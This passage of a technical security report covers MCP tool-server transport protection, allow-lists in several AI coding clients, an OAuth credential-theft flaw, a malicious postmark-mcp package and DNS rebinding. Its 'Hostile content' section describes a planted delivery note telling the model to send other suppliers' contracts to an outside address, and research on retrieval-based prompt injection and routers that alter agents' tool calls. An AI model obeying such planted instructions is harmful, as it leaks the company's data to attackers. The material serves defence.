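Pinning is more useful to non-browser clients, because it works even against a wrongly issued certificate or an added root. It suits a company that controls both the client and the server. If the key changes, every client with only the old pin loses its connection. This may happen just after a break-in, when the company needs to replace the key quickly. A spare key in the client's settings prevents this, provided someone stores its private half safely. Pinning also makes the client reject a company's inspection proxy. Browsers once let websites set pins through a header, but dropped the feature partly because a mistake could lock visitors out of a site for months.

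A company can avoid most of this trouble by pinning its own certificate authority instead of the server's key. If the client accepts only certificates from that authority for `suppliers.example.com`, the server can renew its certificate freely, and the client rejects a false certificate from a public authority.

### Office servers without public names

These checks are hardest to set up for the servers that most need them. Many office tool servers have an address such as `http://toolserver:8080/mcp` or a private IP address. Public certificate authorities can't issue certificates for these because many offices can use the same name or private address, and none of them owns it.

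The simplest solution is usually to give the server a name under a domain the company owns. For example, `suppliers.example.com` can have a public certificate even if the server is reachable only from the office. The company proves it controls the domain by adding a DNS record, so the certificate authority never has to connect to the server. Clients already trust public certificate authorities, so they only need the server's new address.

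This has some drawbacks. The name appears in the public certificate logs, so outsiders can learn that a supplier server exists. A wildcard certificate, which covers every name under `example.com`, avoids this, but if several machines share it, a break-in at any of them exposes the key for all. Certificates also expire after a few months at most, so the company has to automate renewal. The renewal program needs permission to change DNS records, and an attacker who stole that permission could obtain certificates for the company's other names. The company can limit the permission to the one record the program needs.

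A private certificate authority can issue certificates for any internal name or IP address and keep them out of public logs. The company has to install the authority's root certificate on every device, and separately in programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities. This is manageable on laptops the company administers but harder on contractors' machines. Anyone who steals the authority's private key could impersonate any site to those devices. The company can reduce this risk by restricting the root certificate to internal names, but it should test that its clients enforce the restriction.

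With mutual TLS, the client also has a certificate, which the server checks during the handshake. The naming problem remains, because the server still needs a certificate that the client can verify. Mutual TLS does help against stolen tokens. Hardt recommends tying an access token to a secret that its user must prove they hold, through either mutual TLS or Demonstration of Proof of Possession (DPoP). Mutual TLS also limits an attacker who has fooled a careless client. The attacker can still invent replies, but can't log in to the real server as the employee, because the client's signature covers only its handshake with the attacker. The company has to issue, renew and revoke a certificate for each client, and not every AI application has a setting for one.

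A tunnel can protect traffic to a server that can't use TLS. One option is a VPN, but if it drops, a client with an `http` address may send its next request unprotected. A tunnel over SSH, a protocol for secure connections to another computer, fails more safely. It can make the tool server appear at a loopback address on the laptop. If the tunnel drops, requests fail because traffic to a loopback address never leaves the computer. SSH also relies on an identity check. On the first connection it shows the fingerprint of the server's key, and a user who accepts it without comparing it with the real one may be connecting to the attacker.

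Public certificates for internal names generally require the least work on each client if the company owns a domain. A private certificate authority makes more sense for a company that already manages its devices centrally or needs to keep server names secret. A tunnel is a good temporary measure for old servers.

### Why loopback connections are an exception

Plain HTTP is acceptable on a loopback address because an attacker on the network can't intercept traffic that stays inside one computer. TLS would also be awkward there, because no public authority issues certificates for `localhost`, and a developer who shipped the same certificate and private key with every copy of a program would be giving every user the key.

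The exception doesn't cover other programs or users on the same machine, which may be able to connect to the server. For local servers, the Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends stdio. If a developer uses HTTP instead, it recommends restricting access, for instance by requiring a token or using a Unix domain socket, a connection point that the operating system can protect with file permissions.

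Websites can also reach a local server through DNS rebinding. The user opens a malicious page, and the attacker then changes the DNS answer for that page's name to 127.0.0.1. The browser treats the new address as the same website, so it lets the page send requests to the local tool server. TLS would stop this because the server couldn't present a certificate for the attacker's name. Plain HTTP has no such check, so the Model Context Protocol's transport rules require the server to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a request came from, and reject invalid values.

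### What MCP requires

MCP's documents use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer may set aside with good reason. The relevant requirements and recommendations for the 2026-07-28 revision come from the transport rules, the authorization specification, the security guidance and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*.

| Rule | Strength |
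|---|---|
| The login server's endpoints use HTTPS | MUST |
| The address that receives the user after login uses HTTPS or `localhost` | MUST |
| Implementations follow OAuth 2.1's section on communication security | MUST |
| HTTP implementations that support authorization follow MCP's authorization specification | SHOULD |
| Clients require HTTPS for login-related addresses in production | SHOULD |
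| Clients apply the same check to redirects | SHOULD |
| HTTP servers check the `Origin` header | MUST |
| HTTP servers that run locally listen only on a loopback address | SHOULD |
| HTTP servers authenticate all connections | SHOULD |

None of these rules directly requires HTTPS for ordinary tool messages. The Model Context Protocol's Streamable HTTP page, which governs those messages, uses an `https` address in its example but has no rule about encryption. Authorization is optional, so a server that doesn't use it can send its tool descriptions and results over plain HTTP and still conform to the standard.

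MCP's authorization indirectly requires HTTPS for servers that use it. Model Context Protocol defines such a server as an OAuth resource server. Hardt requires HTTPS for all the addresses that a resource server exposes as part of OAuth, and separately requires encryption and integrity protection between the client and the resource server to keep tokens secret. Tool messages travel in the same requests as the tokens, so they get the same protection.

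The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization specification tells implementers to follow OAuth's section on communication security, but it spells out only the rules for the login server and for the address that receives the user after login. A developer who doesn't read the OAuth section might wrongly conclude that the tool server's own endpoint is exempt. MCP also only recommends that HTTP servers with authorization follow this specification, so a server that accepts a pasted API key under its own scheme may fall outside the OAuth rules.

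Adding one sentence to MCP's transport page to require HTTPS for every endpoint that isn't on a loopback address would fix this. Until MCP has such a rule, a company can't assume that a product encrypts its tool traffic just because it conforms to the standard.

### Does MCP leave certificate checks optional?

Shen and colleagues claim that MCP's outdated HTTP+SSE transport doesn't require certificate validation or pinning, and that this leaves it open to interception. Streamable HTTP's rules don't mention certificates, so they don't require validation or pinning either.

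The HTTP standard requires a client that opens an `https` address to verify the server's identity, so MCP doesn't need to repeat the rule. For servers with OAuth authorization, Hardt restates it and makes certificate checks compulsory. A client that accepts any certificate breaks these standards, and MCP gives it no exemption. MCP's real omission is that it doesn't require HTTPS for every remote server.

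Shen and colleagues' examples support this reading. In one, a developer in a coffee shop connects over plain HTTP. In another, a client accepts a certificate for the attacker's own domain. In the last, an attacker hijacks DNS and presents a certificate they made themselves. HTTPS with the ordinary checks would stop all three. In their summary table, Shen and colleagues attribute the risk to the lack of mandatory pinning, but pinning adds protection only when a certificate passes those checks but is fraudulent, as happened after the break-in at DigiNotar.

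## What does an endpoint allow-list add to encryption?

With TLS, a client can verify that it has reached the server named in its settings. It can't tell whether that server is trustworthy, because anyone who owns a domain can get a valid certificate for it. An endpoint allow-list addresses this by letting a client or network connect only to endpoints the company has chosen.

An allow-list has a different weakness. It checks the address but not the machine that answers. If `http://suppliers.example.com/mcp` is on the list, the client accepts a reply from that address whether the supplier server or an attacker's device on the same Wi-Fi sent it.

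The two measures therefore work best together. The list limits the client to server names the company has approved, and the certificate check confirms that the server that answers holds the key for the requested name. A list can also enforce encryption. If every entry for a remote server begins with `https://`, a client set to use `http` by mistake gets an error instead of an unprotected connection.

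### Five attacks compared

Suppose the company has approved its supplier server at `suppliers.example.com`, and an attacker owns the domains `example.net` and `example.org`. In the table below, "list only" means plain HTTP with an exact allow-list entry, and "TLS only" means HTTPS with certificate checks but no list. With a list, the client checks every address against it, including redirect targets.

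| Attack | Neither | List only | TLS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's device intercepts traffic to `suppliers.example.com` | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A false DNS answer sends the client to the attacker's machine | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The supplier server redirects the client to `files.example.org` | Succeeds | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
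| An employee adds the lookalike `suppliers.example.net`, which has a valid certificate | Succeeds | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The attacker takes over the approved supplier server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The allow-list doesn't stop interception, because the client is calling an approved address, `suppliers.example.com`. TLS stops it because the attacker's device can't present a valid certificate for that domain.

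A false DNS answer also leaves the name unchanged, so a list of names still approves the connection. A firewall that lists IP addresses would reject an unfamiliar address, but an attacker on the same local network could keep the correct IP address and send false ARP answers instead. With TLS, the client rejects the attacker's machine in both cases.

In the redirect attack, the supplier's server might be forwarding requests to an old address, `files.example.org`, on a domain that expired and that the attacker then bought. TLS doesn't stop this, because the attacker's host presents a valid certificate for its own name. The allow-list blocks the connection because `files.example.org` isn't on it. If the client checks only the address in its settings against the list, however, the redirect succeeds despite both measures.

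The lookalike server differs from the real one only in the last part of its name. An employee might copy its address from a fraudulent email or a web search. The attacker owns the domain, so the certificate is valid and TLS gives no warning. The allow-list blocks the connection because the company has not approved that name.

Neither measure stops an attacker who controls the approved server, because its address and certificate are both correct.

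A company that still uses plain HTTP should therefore move to HTTPS before it spends time on an allow-list. On an unencrypted connection, the list stops none of the attacks that depend on being on the network path. It can block redirects, but that matters little there because an attacker who can write the reply doesn't need to send the client elsewhere.

### Where to enforce the list

A company can enforce an allow-list in the client's settings, at a gateway or in its network equipment. How much of a connection is visible differs between these places.

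| Enforcement point | What it can check over HTTPS | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Client settings | The full URL, and the command that starts a local server | Other programs on the same computer |
| Gateway | The full URL, plus every tool call and result | Local stdio servers, and connections that bypass the gateway |
| Outbound proxy | Host and port | The path, unless the proxy decrypts the traffic |
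| Firewall | IP address and port, and often the host name | The path, and traffic that stays within one local network |

The client can refuse an address before it sends anything. It is also the only one of these that can control stdio servers, whose messages never reach the network. But each client has its own settings, so an allow-list in one application doesn't restrict another that an employee installs.

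A gateway is a server that receives clients' calls and passes them on to approved tool servers, so clients don't connect to those servers directly. The client's TLS connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read each message and apply finer rules, such as allowing one tool and blocking another. According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend moving identity checks, permissions and logging to a layer in front of the tool servers. A gateway can also store the approved tool definitions and alert an administrator when one changes, which few clients do themselves. Dhamsania considers checks on the individual server suitable for a single internal tool, but a gateway better for more than a handful of servers.

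Like a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic, the gateway has to check the tool servers' certificates itself, and anyone who breaks into it can read and change every message. The company also has to block direct connections to the tool servers, or the list will apply only to people who choose to use the gateway.

An outbound proxy can read the whole URL of a plain HTTP request, but only the host and port of an HTTPS one. To open an HTTPS connection, the client sends the proxy a request to connect to `suppliers.example.com` on port 443, then encrypts everything that follows, including the `/mcp` at the end of the address. Encryption therefore makes an allow-list enforced at the proxy less precise. The company could recover the path through TLS inspection, but that brings its own risks.

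Firewalls filter traffic mainly by IP address. Thousands of unrelated sites can share one address at a large cloud provider, so allowing that address for one tool server may also allow the other sites. Many firewalls also read the host name that the client sends at the start of the TLS handshake. This name is usually unencrypted, although a newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello can hide it.

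Proxies and firewalls cover every program on the office network, including AI applications the company doesn't know about. They don't protect a laptop in a café unless its traffic goes through the company's VPN. They also usually can't inspect traffic between two machines on the same local network, such as the employee's laptop and the supplier server. For an internal server like that one, the list has to be in the client or at a gateway.

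### Matching the whole address

An exact entry specifies the scheme, host, port and path. Suppose the list contains only `https://suppliers.example.com/mcp`. The client should reject each of these addresses:

| Address in the client's settings | What differs | What the client would reach |
|---|---|---|
| `http://suppliers.example.com/mcp` | Scheme | The right name, with no proof of who answers |
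| `https://suppliers.example.net/mcp` | Host | A server that someone else owns |
| `https://suppliers.example.com:8443/mcp` | Port | A different program on the same machine |
| `https://suppliers.example.com/test/mcp` | Path | A different tool server at the same host |

A certificate doesn't specify a port or a path, so a client that uses TLS but has no allow-list would accept the last two addresses. The path is especially important on hosting platforms that put many customers' tool servers under one host name.

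The software must convert both addresses to a standard form before comparing them. Capitalization doesn't matter in a host name but can in a path, and an `https` address without a port means port 443. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes using this kind of conversion to prevent evasion.

Many lists also accept patterns, in which an asterisk stands for any text. These save work but can allow more than the administrator intended. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* gives several examples for Claude Code:

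- `*://mcp.example.com/*` matches any scheme, so it permits plain HTTP.
- `https://*.example.com/*` matches every subdomain, which could include a forgotten test server.
- `https://mcp.example.com` has no path, so it matches every path on that host.

An asterisk in the host name also affects which ports an entry matches. According to Anthropic, an entry that gives no port matches only the scheme's default port if the host name is written out in full, but matches every port if the host name contains an asterisk. An administrator who replaces `mcp.example.com` with `*.example.com` therefore allows every port as well as the other subdomains.

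Matching on a server's display name is weaker still. In most clients, the user picks that name when adding the server, so it gives no information about where the server is. Both Anthropic and GitHub say that a name entry is not a security control.

Claude Code accepts a name match for a remote server only if the allow-list has no URL entries. This can surprise an administrator who mixes types of entry in one list. In one of Anthropic's examples, the list contains the name `github` and the command for an approved local program. Local servers then have to match the command, but Claude Code accepts any remote server called `github`, whatever its address. Adding one URL entry prevents this, because every remote server then has to match a URL.

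For stdio servers, the list contains commands instead of addresses. This affects people who use mcp-remote, because the application starts it as a local server and the remote address appears only as part of the command:

```json
["npx", "-y", "mcp-remote@0.1.21", "https://suppliers.example.com/mcp"]
```

Claude Code requires every part of the command to match, in order. With this entry, a user can't change the address or add `--allow-http`. But Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't compare environment variables. The command would still match if the same configuration turned off certificate checks through `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED`. To control the variables too, the administrator has to define the whole server in `managed-mcp.json`.

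### Allow-lists in three clients

The AI programming tools Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex each have an allow-list for MCP servers. Copilot works inside several editors, including Microsoft's VS Code.

| | Claude Code | VS Code with GitHub Copilot | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list matches | URL, command or name | URL, command or name | Name, together with URL or command |
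| Who sets it | Administrators, in managed settings | Enterprise owners, in a managed settings file | Administrators, in a requirements file or online |
| Can users widen it? | Yes, unless the administrator locks the list | No, but owners can let teams set their own lists | No |

By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any tool server. An administrator can add an allow-list, but Claude Code normally combines it with any list in the user's own settings, so the user can approve more servers. Setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true prevents this. Anthropic warns that a similarly named setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, doesn't lock the server list.

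Claude Code's allow-list doesn't apply to built-in servers or to connectors that the Claude desktop app supplies directly. Administrators control those connectors in the organisation's settings on claude.ai.

A company can also send approved servers to its employees through the `managedMcpServers` setting. Claude Code rejects any address in this setting that doesn't begin with `https://`, including one that points to the user's own computer. Employees can turn these servers off but can't edit their addresses. For the supplier server, this would remove the risk that someone types `http` by mistake. The setting doesn't stop employees from adding other servers, so the company still needs the allow-list.

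GitHub released its current allow-list in August 2026. The Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and VS Code all enforce it. GitHub says the policy "fails closed", meaning the client blocks a server if its configuration is malformed or the client can't verify it. If a company has policies at several levels, a server has to pass all of them.

GitHub also has an older method, in which a company runs its own registry of approved servers. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) announced this method for the standard version of VS Code and described checking remote servers by both name and URL. *MCP private registry enforcement* now describes checking only the name or ID, and users can bypass this check by editing a configuration file. *MCP server usage in your company* recommends GitHub's managed settings file instead. A company that set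 up a registry in 2025 may therefore have weaker protection than it expects.

Codex enables an MCP server only if its name and its URL or command both match the same approved entry. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* uses a full URL in its example. If the allow-list is present but empty, Codex disables every server.

Codex is less strict when it can't load the rules. Administrators can deliver them through OpenAI's online service, and Codex keeps a signed copy on the computer. If it has no valid copy and can't reach the service, it continues without those rules, so a new laptop on an unreliable network could run Codex without an allow-list. A company can avoid this by also putting the list in a local rules file, which Codex uses wherever the online rules are missing.

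An agent can also reach the internet without a tool server, for example by running a command that downloads a file. OpenAI documents a separate list of permitted domains for commands that Codex runs in its sandbox, a restricted environment. If a company sets only the MCP list, those commands can reach any domain unless the sandbox has no network access.

### Addresses in a server's replies

Claude Code checks a server against the list before loading it and again when the user reconnects. Both checks happen too early to catch an address that arrives in one of the server's replies. The login metadata contains several such addresses, including those of the login page and the endpoint that issues access tokens.

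If the client doesn't check these addresses, a malicious tool server could make an application send its login credentials to the attacker. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports such a flaw in the official MCP software kit for Python. The maintainers published it as advisory GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99.

The attack uses three credentials. The client secret is a long-lived password that identifies the application to the login server. The authorization code is a short-lived code that the login server issues after the user approves access. The PKCE proof key is a one-time value meant to make a stolen authorization code useless. The client normally sends all three to the login server's token endpoint and receives an access token in return.

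In one version of the attack, the login goes as follows:

1. The application connects to the malicious server and asks where to log in.
2. The server supplies metadata with the real login page but with the attacker's address as the token endpoint.
3. The user opens the real login page and approves the access.
4. The real login server returns an authorization code to the application.
5. The application sends the code, the proof key and the client secret to the attacker.
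6. The attacker passes them to the real token endpoint and receives a valid access token.

The security firm Cycode, which reported the flaw, carried out this exchange in a test. The user is unlikely to notice the attack because the login page is genuine. Applications that log in without a user are even easier to attack because nobody has to approve anything. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 for these applications and 6.5 for those where a user has to log in.

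TLS doesn't prevent this attack, since the attacker's token endpoint can have a valid certificate for its own name. An allow-list that covers only tool servers would block an unknown malicious server, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over an approved one. If the tool server uses plain HTTP, an attacker on the network should also be able to send the false metadata in its place. The Hacker News reports that the only workaround for older versions of the kit is to connect only to trusted servers, but that isn't enough over plain HTTP. A list that also covers token endpoints would stop step 5, because the attacker's address wouldn't be on it.

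The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 of the kit when an application uses it as a client over HTTP with one of its built-in OAuth login components. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. In these versions, the client determines the expected login server before it fetches the metadata, and rejects metadata that names a different one.

For two components that log in without a user, the advisory says "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". This setting names the login server the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 of the kit issues a warning if the setting is missing, but Python hides that kind of warning by default. Developers should also clear stored client registrations after the update, because the old ones aren't tied to a login server. If the application may have connected to an untrusted server, the company should replace the client secret and revoke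 its tokens.

A researcher who writes as felixbillieres described the same kind of attack on an MCP software kit and traced it to a missing check. RFC 8414, an OAuth standard, requires the login server's name in the metadata to match the address from which the client fetched that metadata. An attacker can copy the real login server's name into false metadata but can't publish that metadata at the real server's HTTPS address.

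The July 2026 revision of MCP added a different check, in which the login server returns its own name with the authorization code and the client compares it with the name it expected. Dhamsania lists this as a requirement of that revision, but later in the same article advises developers to adopt it before it becomes mandatory. This check alone wouldn't stop the attack above, because the code comes from the genuine login server and the attacker has copied that server's name into the false metadata, so the names match. Applications that log in without a user don't receive an authorization code, so they have nothing to compare.

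Requiring every login address to have the same host name would break some legitimate services. Google, for example, has its login page at `accounts.google.com` and its token endpoint at `oauth2.googleapis.com`, so an administrator who lists login addresses has to include both.

Two other flaws in the Python kit involved addresses from a server. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports that the client followed redirects to any host and sent custom headers, and sometimes the request body, to that host. In the other flaw, a server could put a web address or a local file path in the schema for a tool's results, and the client would open it while checking a result against the schema. In both cases, the address in the client's settings could have been on an allow-list.

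Clients that run in a data centre can often reach internal services that outsiders can't, and a malicious reply could direct a client to one of them. Model Context Protocol recommends blocking private IP addresses and sending login-related requests through an outbound proxy that refuses internal destinations. A company whose login server has a private address can make an exception for that endpoint.

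### What a list costs

Someone has to review each server before it goes on the list. The makers of Cline advise companies to read the server's source code and check its permissions, the data it uses, and whether its developers still maintain it. This could take hours for a single server, and companies usually can't read the code of a commercial server. Reviews also have to continue after approval, because the server's owner can change its tools at any time.

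Stricter matching means more upkeep. The mcp-remote entry above includes a version number, so the administrator has to edit it for each update, and a delay could leave staff on a version with a known flaw. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* describes a looser rule for local servers in Amp, another programming agent. Approving a software package there covers every version of it, which saves work but also lets in new releases that nobody has reviewed.

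The client's own rules can change too. Since version 2.1.259, Claude Code no longer applies the allow-list to most servers that a company deploys through `managed-mcp.json`. Anthropic warns that any of those servers the company had blocked with the list start loading after the update without notice. Administrators should therefore test the list after each major update. They can try to add an unlisted server, then the `http` version of a listed one, and confirm that the client refuses both.

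A list also blocks legitimate work. An employee who needs a new tool has to wait for review, and may turn to another AI application that the list doesn't cover. Poor error messages make this worse. If a new rule blocks a server that someone already uses in Claude Code, the server disappears from the list of connections without a warning. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users in advance.

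Failing closed has a similar drawback. If a computer running Amp can't reach the company's registry, it blocks every MCP server it would otherwise start, so a registry fault can stop work for everyone. Codex avoids this when it continues without its online rules, but it then has no allow-list during the fault. For agents that can change payment details, a short interruption is probably less harmful than running without a list. Storing the list in a file on each computer mostly avoids this choice, because the client can read it without a network connection.

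Stale entries are a security problem as well as a nuisance. Suppose the company stops using an outside tool server but leaves it on the list, and the server's owner later lets the domain expire. An attacker could then buy the domain, as with the outdated registry listings that Ox Security found, and connections from any client that still has the old address would pass both the TLS check and the allow-list.

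Patterns such as `https://*.example.com/*` carry a related risk even though the company owns the domain. A subdomain may still point to a cloud service that the company has cancelled, and on some platforms another customer can claim the old address.

Anthropic describes an option that records which MCP servers and tools people use in Claude Code. An administrator could collect these records for a few weeks before enforcing an allow-list, to learn which servers staff depend on and block fewer requests on the first day. Later, the records make it easier to find entries that nobody uses. Each entry should also have a named owner and a review date, because a server that someone needs once a year can look abandoned.

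## What still gets through when both are in place?

With HTTPS and an endpoint allow-list, a client connects only to servers the company has approved, and nobody on the network can change their replies. Neither measure checks what a reply contains. An approved server can still send something harmful if an attacker has changed its code or if it passes on text that an outsider wrote. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can also alter messages, and a web page can sometimes call a tool server without involving the AI application.

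### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails from their software. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server for Postmark, was secretly copying its users' emails to the server's developer. The Hacker News (2025) repeated a description of it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

The developer had copied the code of Postmark's own tool server from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, the public registry from which npx downloads packages. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put an extra address in the blind carbon copy (BCC) field of every email, where the other recipients couldn't see it.

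If an employee asked the assistant to email a contract to a customer, the following would happen:

1. The model calls the email tool with the customer's address, a subject and the text.
2. The application may show these inputs to the employee, who approves them.
3. postmark-mcp, running on the employee's own computer, adds the BCC address.
4. It submits the email to Postmark, which delivers it to the customer and to the attacker.
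5. The tool reports that it has sent the email.

TLS couldn't prevent the package from adding a BCC address to emails, because nobody altered a message in transit. The package connected to the real Postmark service, and the BCC address was a normal part of the request. A firewall that let the computer reach only Postmark wouldn't have helped either, because Postmark's own mail servers sent the copy. The approval prompt appeared before the package added the address, and the model received only a report of success.

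Postmark says that it had no involvement with the postmark-mcp package, that it had not published its tool server on npm, and that its own service was unaffected. So a company that approved the package had approved an impostor. But a reviewer who read one of the first 15 versions would probably have found nothing harmful.

Koi's automated scanner flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions, and Koi's researchers then read the code. Koi sells this scanner, so it has an interest in making the case look serious. But Postmark confirmed the hidden copying, and Spectra Assure's *postmark-mcp* also credits malware reports to Snyk, ReversingLabs and the open-source security group OpenSSF.

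The number of victims is much less certain. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The attacker would then have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but Koi admits that this is a guess. Koi also describes the package as a long-trusted part of developers' daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version.

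The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this didn't remove it from computers that already had it. Koi advised users to uninstall it, search their email logs for the domain `giftshop.club` and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

An allow-list that matches the whole command for starting a local server could have blocked version 1.0.16 if the entry named an exact earlier version, but an entry without a version number would have let it through.

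### Takeovers of genuine servers

An attacker can also take over a genuine tool server. In November 2025, OSV, a public database of flaws and malware in open-source software, listed three versions of `@postman/postman-mcp-server` as malicious. Postman, which is unrelated to Postmark, makes software for testing web services. Only accounts that Postman authorises can publish under the `@postman` prefix, so the attacker probably took over an account or the company's release process. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares this kind of threat to the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks, in which attackers hid malicious code in widely used software.

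With a remote server, the company can't pin a version, and the operator or an intruder can change the code at any time. An intruder on the supplier server could return a false account number for Norvik Paper to every employee. The company could catch this by confirming changed bank details with the supplier by phone, using a number it already had.

### Hostile content from an honest server

Tool servers often return text that their operators didn't write, such as web pages, emails and support tickets. Suppose the supplier server lets suppliers add delivery notes to their own records through a web form. An attacker with a supplier's login writes a note with instructions for the model to look up other suppliers' contracts and email them to an outside address. When an employee asks about a delivery, the server returns the note, and TLS ensures that it arrives unchanged.

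*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes tests of such an attack on eighteen models with six malicious prompts. The researchers hid a prompt in a document that the agent could search, then had an ordinary user ask a harmless question. The attacker never contacted the agent and only had to wait for it to retrieve the document. The search system divides documents into short passages, so the researchers kept the whole prompt within one passage to make retrieval more likely. The tests therefore show how models respond once they have read the prompt, but not how often they would retrieve it.

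The server's operator can reduce the risk by omitting text written by outsiders from replies that don't need it. But an employee who asks about a delivery does need the delivery note, and some models follow hidden instructions far more often than others. So the company also has to limit what the agent can do after it reads hostile text.

### Gateways that decrypt traffic

A company gateway decrypts each message before passing it on to the tool server, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway can change any message. Model Context Protocol's current transport rules let a server mark tool inputs, such as a region, that the client must copy into HTTP headers for gateways to read. But the gateway still has to decrypt everything to read those headers, because they are encrypted along with the rest of the message.

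The best evidence of such abuse comes from LLM API routers, services that relay messages between an agent and a language model. Their connection is separate from the one to a tool server, but they decrypt and re-encrypt traffic in the same way. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls, and 17 used login credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic.

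A short test may not expose a malicious router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), an account of the full study, describes one router that behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only when an agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running commands without asking for approval. Most of the routers studied came from Chinese-language marketplaces and online communities, and the study left out enterprise deployments, so it doesn't show how often a company's own gateway misbehaves.

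A company's own gateway can have flaws, though. Crosley describes CVE-2026-84377 in LiteLLM, a router that companies can run themselves. An attacker with any user's login could make the router send its stored keys for model providers to a server the attacker chose. LiteLLM had checked requests against an incomplete list of forbidden parameters. TLS wouldn't prevent this, but a firewall that lets the gateway connect only to approved providers would.

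An attacker needs to change very little. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a single field in model replies while an agent fixed real bugs in Django, a web framework. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check.

Luo and colleagues propose that the model provider sign the parts of each reply that determine the agent's actions. A small program on the user's computer verifies the signature before the agent acts. In their tests, the scheme rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and increased response time by 0.0167%.

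Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, put the part of the router that handles decrypted messages into an enclave, an area of a computer that even its administrator can't read or change. Before sending anything, the client checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the code in the enclave. Four types of attack that worked on an ordinary router all failed, and the enclave added about six milliseconds per request. The fingerprint check proves which code is running, but someone still has to check that the code is harmless. Xie and colleagues kept the enclave code to 851 lines to make that practical.

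Either method would need changes before a company could use it for tool traffic. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no deployed way to sign tool-call arguments in MCP. Tool servers would have to start signing their results, and clients would have to check the signatures. If the gateway had a good reason to change a result, such as removing personal data, the change would invalidate the signature. Xie and colleagues' enclave passes messages on unchanged, so a company that wants its gateway to filter tool calls would have to put the filter inside the enclave too, which adds code to review.

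Checks in the client are available now but are easier to evade. Crosley reports on one that blocked commands downloading from unlisted domains or installing unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 altered commands in a synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. But every attack got through when the attacker knew about the check and adapted to it, for example by putting the malicious file on a permitted domain.

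### How a web page can reach a local tool server

In DNS rebinding, a malicious web page uses the visitor's browser to send requests to a tool server on the visitor's own computer. The page gets around the same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes how browsers treat two addresses as the same website if their scheme, host name and port match, regardless of the IP address behind the name.

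Suppose a developer runs a database tool server at `http://127.0.0.1:8000/mcp` without authentication, and an attacker owns the domain `example.net`:

1. The developer opens a page that loads content from `http://example.net:8000`. The attacker's DNS server gives the address of the attacker's web server and tells the browser to keep that answer only briefly.
2. The browser loads a script from the attacker's web server.
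3. The DNS answer expires. When the browser asks again, the attacker's DNS server returns 127.0.0.1.
4. The script sends a tool call to `http://example.net:8000/mcp`. The browser now connects to the developer's own computer, and the tool server runs the call.
5. The scheme, name and port haven't changed, so the browser lets the script read the result and pass it to the attacker.

Unlike interception, this attack doesn't require the attacker to be near the network path. The attacker needs a domain and a visitor. The page sends new messages to the tool server instead of altering those between the server and the AI application. Because the AI application isn't involved, its allow-list, its approval prompts and the model's caution have no effect.

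The same method can reach other machines on the local network or through a VPN. If the supplier server used plain HTTP and had no authentication, an outsider could query it through an employee's browser despite the office firewall. HTTPS would prevent this, but local tool servers rarely use it, so they need another check.

The browser can't make that check reliably. According to GitHub, browsers resist the attack by storing DNS answers for longer, and some also restrict access from public websites to local addresses, but attackers have found ways around both.

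The server can recognise the request by its headers. The `Host` header contains the hostname and port from the URL the browser requested, here `example.net:8000`, whereas a genuine client would send `127.0.0.1:8000` or `localhost:8000`. The `Origin` header identifies the website whose script made the request. The server should compare each header with a fixed list of permitted values. Checking only that the two headers match would miss the attack, because after DNS rebinding both contain the attacker's domain.

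The `Host` and `Origin` checks each cover a case that the other misses. Browsers usually leave `Origin` out of a GET request if the page and the server appear to be the same website. Older MCP versions used GET requests to open message streams, so a server that still supports those versions needs the `Host` check. A malicious page can also call `http://127.0.0.1:8000` directly, without DNS rebinding, in which case the `Host` header is correct and only `Origin` identifies the attacker's site. The browser normally won't let the page read the reply, but a carelessly written server might already have run the call.

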